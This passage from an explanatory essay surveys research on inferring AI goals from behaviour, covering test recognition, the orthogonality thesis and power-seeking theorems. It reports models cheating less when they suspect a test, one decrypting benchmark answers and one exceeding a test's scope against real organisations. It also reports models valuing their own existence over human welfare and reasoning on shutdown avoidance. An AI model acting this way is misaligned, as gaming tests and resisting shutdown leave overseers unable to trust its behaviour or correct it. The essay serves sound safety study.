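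A better reply is that a more capable agent reliably gets its way, so it can't always be doing the opposite of what it wants. This excludes the reversed pair, but only if we already know that the agent is competent. We can't learn that just by watching it succeed, because what counts as success depends on what it wants. Evidence about its origins would help, since evolution, for instance, would be unlikely to produce a species that always acted against its own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative assumptions, and they think humans must share some, because people often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Assumptions that work between humans may not work for an alien or a god.

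### When the observer knows the aim

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks how well we could predict an agent's decisions in a new environment if we knew that it was competent and what it was trying to achieve. The paper assumes that the agent behaves as if it had a model of what causes what, and that it makes whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to that model. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and the observer can measure it. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer has seen how each available decision turns out there.

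The agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

In the main example, an AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Each patient is in one of five equally likely hidden states, which stand for everything else that matters, such as fitness. Blood pressure and the outcome are each either 0 or 1, and an outcome of 1 is good. The AI may have either of two internal models. Each pair of numbers in this table gives the outcomes of treatments 0 and 1, in that order.

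| Hidden state | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes, both models | Pressure fixed at 1, first model | Pressure fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models match everything the observer has seen. Now suppose the AI treats patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. An AI with the first model expects 0.2 from treatment 0 and 0.8 from treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with the second model expects 0.8 from treatment 0 and 0.4 from treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 0. The models differ only on states 2, 3 and 5, where blood pressure would normally be 0 and nobody has seen what happens when it is 1.

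The first theorem of Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when something fixes a variable in this way. The test compares the most the AI could expect from the decision, counting every unseen case as a success, with the least it could expect from each alternative, counting every unseen case as a failure. If any alternative still comes out ahead, the AI will not make the original decision. If none does, the AI would favour that decision under at least one model that fits the observations.

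In the example, 60 per cent of patients are unseen cases. The AI might therefore expect anything from 0.2 to 0.8 from treatment 0, and anything from 0.4 to 1 from treatment 1. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 95 per cent of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, each range would be only 0.05 wide, and the observer could rule out a clearly inferior treatment.

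Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges. If the agent learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule anything out. Bellot and colleagues also consider what an agent believes about the harm and unfairness it causes. They measure harm by comparing how patients fare with how they would have fared under a different decision. Behaviour limits what the agent could believe about harm, though sometimes only loosely. In the medical example, the AI might believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 makes nobody worse off, or that it makes 40 per cent of patients worse off. Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer, because under their definition an agent could behave in any way and still believe its decisions are fair.

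The assumptions need not hold exactly, but relaxing them weakens the predictions. In the original example, the observer knows that the AI rates treatment 1 at most 0.4 below treatment 0. Suppose the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, which counts at least 90 per cent of the measured good outcomes as good. It might then rate treatment 1 as much as 0.64 below treatment 0. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the measured one, the difference could be as large as 1, the whole scale.

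People may have observed an agent only while it needed their cooperation, but want to know how it would act if the balance of power shifted and it no longer needed them. They would have no observations of that situation, so the probability of any given action could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A few occasions on which the agent could have harmed someone without consequences would reveal more than years of helpful service.

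### Agents that recognise a test

Such occasions are hard to arrange if the agent can recognise them. The AI in the medical example does not care what observers conclude, but an agent that wants people to trust it, or to leave it switched on, has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks someone is watching.

Suppose a well-motivated agent always behaves well, while a badly motivated one behaves well only in tests it recognises. If the badly motivated agent fails to recognise one test in ten, it has only about a 12 per cent chance of passing twenty in a row, so twenty passes are fairly strong evidence of good motives. If it fails to recognise one in a thousand, it has a 98 per cent chance of passing all twenty, and the passes are almost no evidence of good motives. Good conduct becomes weaker evidence as agents get better at recognising tests.

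Current AI models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety test results. According to the card, the model treated the situation as a test in 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, and this influenced a choice it made. The figures for the earlier models Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 per cent. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) notes that Chinese models had shown almost none of it only a few months earlier.

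Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour, but it can make the model look more honest than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. This was one task and one line of text, but an observer who had seen only the version with that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold.

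Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and correct and incorrect purposes moved the results in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong purpose most often. These models seem to have been responding to what they thought the testers wanted, which could make them look either worse or better than they were.

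Bad conduct in a test is more revealing than good conduct, but its motive may still be unclear. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and gave it access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model could have caused the same damage whether it knew it was affecting outsiders or mistook their computers for part of the simulation. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity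 tests.

### Changing what the agent can gain

An observer who can intervene doesn't have to rely on an agent's good conduct alone to infer its goals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would want to just as much if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

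One way to test whether an agent is pursuing an outcome is to guarantee that outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply this test to an AI that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the AI, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another AI, trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

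Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple.

Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intention can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped once the user had that knowledge. More likely, the extra sentence drew its attention to the danger. Ward and colleagues prove that the test identifies an agent's real intentions if the agent chooses the best policy after every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so, but GPT-4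 meets these conditions only approximately.

An AI might be helpful only because helping keeps it switched on. Experimenters could test this by guaranteeing that it stays on whether or not it helps, and seeing whether it keeps helping. The AI has to believe the guarantee, because a self-interested AI that suspected a trick would keep helping, just as a caring one would. To find out what an agent would do if nobody could stop it, experimenters would have to give it that power or convincingly pretend to, and a more capable agent is more likely to see through the pretence.

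### Looking inside

With an AI, people can also examine the mechanism that produces the behaviour, which could settle some questions that behaviour can't. For example, a mechanism that searches for the highest value differs from one that searches for the lowest, even if both choose the same acts. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the observer has only the policy, so it does not show that inspecting the mechanism must fail. But someone would still have to identify which part of the mechanism represents value.

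Recent work has concentrated on finding out whether a model thinks it is being tested. Counting its remarks about this is unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30 per cent more such remarks than for Opus 4.6, an increase Anthropic attributed mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic no longer relies on such remarks alone. Anthropic also looked for signs of unstated awareness in the network's internal activity and studied the effects of suppressing them.

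The 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from a similar method. An investigator reviews each transcript using interpretability tools, which turn a network's internal activity into something readable, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers could estimate both by suppressing the awareness and comparing the model's behaviour before and after, provided that the intervention didn't disturb anything else.

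These methods recover some of an AI's beliefs about its situation, which Bellot and colleagues showed cannot always be inferred from behaviour, but they do not recover its final goal. Two AIs could show the same awareness of being tested even if one behaves well to avoid being switched off and the other simply does what it thinks the testers want. A far more capable AI might also represent its goals using concepts that humans lack, like the anteater farms that Conitzer's ants could not understand. An alien or a god could hide its inner workings or choose what people saw of them.

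## Whether great intelligence limits what an agent can want

If intelligence determined what an agent wants, an observer could skip most of the work of inferring its purposes. For example, if every sufficiently intelligent mind came to value kindness, humans could trust a superintelligence, an ancient alien civilisation or a god without examining its inner workings.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

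Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In his words, "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph. If one axis measures intelligence and the other lists final goals, almost every point on the graph is a possible agent.

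Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also doesn't claim that every goal is reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner.

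The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people wrongly move from the possibility of an unfriendly AI to the claim that one is likely, or even to the claim that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. The name contributes to the mistake because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a poll reported in the post, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility.

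If nearly all AI developers wanted goals compatible with human life, and could install them as easily as any others, most actual superintelligences would be friendly, even though almost any level of intelligence could still be paired with almost any goal. The orthogonality thesis therefore rules out the claim that a superintelligence must be kind, but it doesn't show that one will probably be indifferent.

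### Whether knowing what is right is enough

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström gives three conditions that must hold for intelligence to guarantee good conduct. There must be objective moral truths (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and knowing them must move the agent to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

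Many philosophers hold at least part of this view. In a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is), cited in Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

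The classic reason to doubt that knowledge alone can motivate an agent is Hume's view that action requires a desire as well as a belief. A reader commenting on the Oxford University Press post gives the example of someone who wants a glass of gin and learns that the glass contains petrol. The person no longer wants to drink it, but only because of what they already wanted. An agent could likewise learn that humans suffer, and even that causing suffering is wrong, and do nothing about it because neither fact bears on anything it wants.

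The orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Bostrom points out that moral beliefs might give an agent some motivation, but a stronger desire could override it. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that would motivate it.

Dung grants internalism in its strongest form but argues that it still doesn't show that a superintelligence would act morally. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor's remark "I ought to keep my promise" is not a genuine moral judgement. Their view is about what counts as a moral judgement, so it gives no reason to expect an agent to become better motivated as it becomes cleverer. If a superintelligence said that killing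 was wrong and then killed everyone, internalists could conclude only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. It would lack the motivation that such a judgement requires, which more skill at planning and prediction would not supply, so its failure to make the judgement need not mean that it understood less than ordinary people do.

Even an agent that always did what was right would spare humans only if morality required it. Häggström recalls an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: if the right thing is to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have moral reasons to turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals and use the other hundred billion galaxies for pleasure.

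### From consistency to kindness

Followers of Immanuel Kant think that reason can shape goals as well as serve them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has argued that anyone who acts on a consistent policy is thereby committed to being ethical. Allan Gibbard replied that there could be a perfectly consistent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) accepts that Korsgaard's view is controversial and tries to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions.

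Petersen argues that most goals are vague. An AI told to maximise paperclips would have to decide whether staples or clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether an object is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it to clip paper. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its final goal was. This seems impossible, because learning requires a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the AI used would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen suggests that coherence could be the standard. The AI would adjust its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal until they fitted together, and he thinks this requirement is too formal to count as a goal itself.

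Coherence also has to hold over time. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to carry her there. Petersen thinks her case shows that a coherent agent must plan as if its future selves will cooperate. An AI could copy and divide itself, so it would find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. He then argues that the same connection links the AI back to its designers, and links them to other people. He thinks an AI that tried to reconcile all these people's goals to settle its own would be reasoning ethically.

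The step backwards is hard to justify. An agent has an obvious reason to make its successors share its goals, since they will then do more of what it wants now, but it has no such reason to adopt its maker's goals. People have sexual desires because those desires led their ancestors to have children, yet people who know this can use contraception without inconsistency. Petersen could reply that an AI still working out its final goal has no settled goal to protect. His argument is more persuasive for such an AI, though he admits that it may not cover one whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. The argument offers less hope about aliens, since tracing their goals backwards would lead to their own ancestors, not to humans.

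The Oxford University Press post describes how Kant's view could make things worse. To be reliably friendly, a superintelligence would have to understand "from the inside" what it is like to have goals that others can thwart, so it would have to be a rational agent. But if the values of rational agents converge, an AI carefully designed to be friendly might one day realise that humans don't matter.

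### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligence depends on an ambiguity. They summarise the case as two premises and a conclusion:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
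3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The first premise concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal and doesn't include questioning that goal. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both.

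Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear AI expect it to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and to conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI that can think about robbing banks and killing people is already thinking about more than the game, and they see no reason why it should stop before it questions the goal of winning.

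Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. An AI that wants paperclips and considers switching to preserving ecosystems would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, so it would nearly always keep the goal it had. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first AI then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

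He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is false for AlphaGo+++.

This reply assumes that "better" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals, which a moral realist would deny. Häggström admits that his defence is somewhat circular. He doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Stuart Armstrong suggested to him that an AI's goals might drift as it reflects and settle at one of a limited number of resting points. This possibility lies between the orthogonality thesis, which implies that almost any goal could be a resting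 point, and the Tall Order, which implies that only one could.

Humans sometimes change their goals after reflection, and often become kinder. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that this is a fact about humans and need not hold for other minds. It distinguishes what an agent wants from what it wants to want. Someone who wishes to be more patient already has a standard by which patience is an improvement. An AI would also have to judge its wants by standards it already had, and those might not favour kindness. Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence could question its goals, but the outcome would depend on what else it cared about at the time.

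### Curiosity and empathy

A more modest hope is that intelligence requires certain feelings that would make a mind more like ours. Curiosity is a good test of this, because an agent that never investigated anything would learn very little. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can investigate without feeling curious, by calculating the value of information.

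Suppose a mining AI can dig one of two seams. It knows that the first holds 10 tonnes of ore. The second is unexplored, with a 30 per cent chance of holding 30 tonnes and a 70 per cent chance of holding none. Without more information, the AI expects 9 tonnes from the unexplored seam, so it digs the known one. If it surveys the unexplored seam first, it can dig there if the survey finds ore and dig the known seam if not, which raises the expected yield to 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 tonnes. The survey is therefore worth up to 6 tonnes to the AI, even if it takes no pleasure in discovery.

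An AI could do without curiosity even when it can't estimate the benefit of an investigation. A person might dig up an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and find treasure. An AI could notice that such investigations sometimes turn up something valuable, and make a policy of investigating oddities whenever doing so takes few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom similarly, imagining a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying different recipes, then make the best one over and over in all the other galaxies. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

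We also couldn't persuade such a mind to adopt human feelings by telling it how pleasant they are. An AI that wanted only titanium cubes would correctly predict that becoming happy would use resources and lead to fewer cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to offering a person a pill that would make them care about nothing but titanium cubes. The person would be glad afterwards to have taken it, but that doesn't give them a reason to take it now.

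These examples show that intelligence doesn't require curiosity, but an actual AI might still be curious. Humans are, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may also come to value some things for their own sake that were at first only useful. They suggest that an AI with a drive like curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That seems likely if the AI values the drive only as a tool. But if it values discovery for its own sake, it has the same reason to keep that value as an AI that wants cubes has to keep wanting them.

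Empathy also helps people predict what others will feel and moves them to help. The first can exist without the second, and a confidence trickster needs only the first. However, the philosopher Peter Railton, whose argument Dung discusses, suggests that minds may learn to respond to moral features of the world together with other features. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, training that produced general intelligence might usually produce some moral sensitivity too. This would depend on how a mind learns, so it might hold only for AIs that learn somewhat as humans do.

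### Counting the possible goals

If intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, we need some other basis for a prior over goals. One approach is to count the possible final goals. There are vastly many, and few of them include human welfare. By this argument, a superintelligence probably won't have a goal that includes human welfare unless something selects strongly for one.

Counting has the same difficulty as neutral priors, since the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? There is no definite answer until someone specifies how to choose the line. If you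 choose its two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

One commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing goals. The post's author answered that most sets of DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution has produced legs without great difficulty. We don't know whether a process that produces AIs could as reliably produce ones that don't kill us.

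Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to a case where we know the answer. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 different rules for answering addition problems agree with all 992 examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers to most other problems. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add. Networks that fail in this way can exist, since other researchers have deliberately made some that are nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

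Belrose and Pope were attacking the argument that AIs will probably hide bad goals during training, but their point applies to any argument that counts possible goals. It shows that training is not a random draw from those goals, but not that training produces kind agents. A network that correctly adds new numbers is still doing the task it was trained on, whereas people worry that a superintelligence will one day have power it never had in training.

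Current language models first learn to imitate huge amounts of human writing and then receive further training on how to behave. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by three co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, argues that this makes AIs' values fairly predictable. Similarly, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitic outbursts by AI models as signs of alien motives, but Barnett and colleagues point out that humans do all of these things.

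Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly talk is weak evidence of a friendly AI, because developers train models until they talk that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings in home-made cookies. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about humans, including how rarely they poison their colleagues, and we have no such record for superintelligences. Training on human text is a good reason to give humanlike goals far more probability than counting possible goals would, though humanlike goals include the ones that lead people to mistreat the weak. This reason doesn't apply to aliens or gods, which have had no such training.

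### What trained models value

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent values. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which it preferred. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. More capable models also had firmer preferences.

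Mazeika and colleagues found cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in scenarios outside its training. More capable models had more consistent values, but developers could still change those values. The researchers inferred these values from models' answers to questions, which may differ from how the models would act.

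Animals are a useful test of how models regard beings weaker than themselves. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked 17 models to identify statements that discriminate against animals because of their species, and to say whether those statements were morally wrong. The models identified 86 per cent of the statements on average but tended not to condemn them. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, identified 89 per cent and condemned 43 per cent. More capable models were not consistently better at either task. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 identified fewer such statements than its chat model V3 but showed more moral concern for animals. As many meat-eaters would, the models condemned using animals for meat less often than using them for fur (28 per cent of the time against 49 per cent).

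*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Someone who asked for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville could get a bullfight, a flamenco show or a cathedral tour. Choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7 per cent of the time and the other nine models much less often, down to 19 per cent for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. The harmful option was always the closest match to the request, so a low score may reflect a tendency to give customers what they ask for more than any attitude to animals. The models did not seem to realise they were being tested.

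When the instructions described the travel company as caring about people, animals and places, every model did better, by 17 to 77 percentage points. GPT-5.5 was among those that improved most, and the two oldest models improved least. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may simply be better at following instructions of any kind. That would fit the orthogonality thesis, since their extra ability would serve whatever values someone gave them.

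Without those instructions, the results varied widely between similar activities. The models avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time. They tended to avoid the activities whose effects on animals had received more public attention. The 13 scenarios are only modest evidence, but they suggest that the models had learned which uses of animals people object to without acquiring much general concern for animals.

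## What can be predicted when the goals are unknown

An agent that wants to count sand and an agent that wants to cure cancer have very different final goals, but both would usually need to keep existing and find resources. An observer who knew neither goal might therefore predict some of what each agent would do.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who was among the first to develop this idea, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid damage, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless something specifically counteracted them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which would want computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess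 books and hire tutors. Such a system might also copy itself and spread the copies out so that losing one would matter less.

Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He gave five examples of things that would serve a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also described exceptions. An AI that can copy itself may not care whether a particular copy survives. An agent that nobody trusts might adopt keeping its agreements as a final goal, and let others verify the change, so that it could make better deals. Intelligence can also use more resources than it is worth. For example, the sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently.

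People often accumulate wealth for status, but Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence with no society to impress could want more than a modest amount of resources. An AI that only wanted to make 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using resources to recheck the count for as long as it had nothing better to do. If an agent could build self-copying spacecraft, launching a single one might bring it the resources of much of the observable universe. Bostrom expects less expansion from agents that lack such technology or face equally powerful competitors. A civilisation that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach.

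Some philosophers dispute individual items on the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. If so, an observer who learned an agent's final goals could not assume the agent would try to keep them.

### The first theorems about power

Survival, resources and intelligence all increase an agent's ability to affect what happens, so later writers often treat them as forms of power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) developed the first formal theory of which choices are best for most goals. They imagine an agent that moves among a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each. They shuffle the rewards among the states and count how many shuffled versions favour each choice. Their main result concerns an agent choosing between two separate parts of its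 environment. If the possibilities in one part include a relabelled copy of those in the other, at least as many shuffled versions favour the first part as the second.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the example of a machine that can shut itself down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. The machine maximizes its average reward over the long run. It can stay forever in one spot in the left room, in either of two spots in the right room, or in shutdown. If we shuffle four different rewards among these four places, shutdown gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time. The machine can also move back and forth between spots, which gives it further alternatives to shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it will therefore avoid shutdown in at least three-quarters of cases. They also suggest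 that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

These results assume that the agent always finds the best policy, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defends as a reasonable way to represent highly intelligent agents. They also assume that the agent's goal is to collect rewards over time, but many goals don't take that form.

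### Tarsney's model

Tarsney wanted a more general result. His observer starts from a symmetric prior over the agent's possible utility functions and assigns zero probability to the agent valuing every outcome equally, because such an agent would have nothing to pursue. This excludes the sea god whose reward is always zero.

In this model, a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's position determines which lotteries it can choose among. Roughly, it has more power when it can choose among more of them. Tarsney defines power precisely in four ways and proves a different result about each.

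| Sense of power | Position A gives more power than position B if | An agent with unknown goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | is more likely to choose A than B |
| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B offers, and every lottery sufficiently close to those | will choose A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A would have more power by inclusion if we swapped the labels on B's outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
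| Permuted interiority | A would have more power by interiority if we swapped the labels on B's outcomes | is more likely to choose A than B |

A weather god illustrates inclusion. It can guarantee rain or sun, and it could move to a position where it could also guarantee snow. Snow has a one in three chance of being its favourite, in which case it will move. Otherwise it gains nothing by moving, and Tarsney assumes that an agent picks at random between equally good options. The chance that it moves is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

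Suppose that if the god stays where it is, rain, sun and snow are equally likely whatever it does. Moving would let it raise the chance of any one of them to 40 per cent, leaving 30 per cent for each of the others. Any god that prefers some kinds of weather to others would benefit, so it will certainly move. It would even take a risk to do so. For example, if it values snow at 1 and the other two at 0, moving raises its expected utility from 1/3 to 0.4, so it would accept any risk below one in six of ending up with permanent rain instead.

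The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, warns that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial. If "power" means being able to get what you want at no cost, then it is useful in the same trivial way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they also imply that agents may take risks to gain power, and that they support some of the items on Bostrom's list. Staying alive does not reduce an agent's options, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do. Free information doesn't reduce them either, because the agent can ignore it.

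Real choices rarely fit the first two definitions, because gaining one ability usually means losing another. The weather god might have to give up rain to gain snow and hail. The permuted definitions can still apply to such trades because they don't depend on which particular outcomes an agent can bring about.

### When more power is no more likely

Permuted inclusion is too weak to predict much. Tarsney shows this with an example that has three outcomes, and we can use the three from the discussion of neutral priors. An agent must choose between going up, which leads to a single lottery, and going down, which lets it choose between two lotteries.

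| | Humans flourish | Humans survive unnoticed | Humans die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
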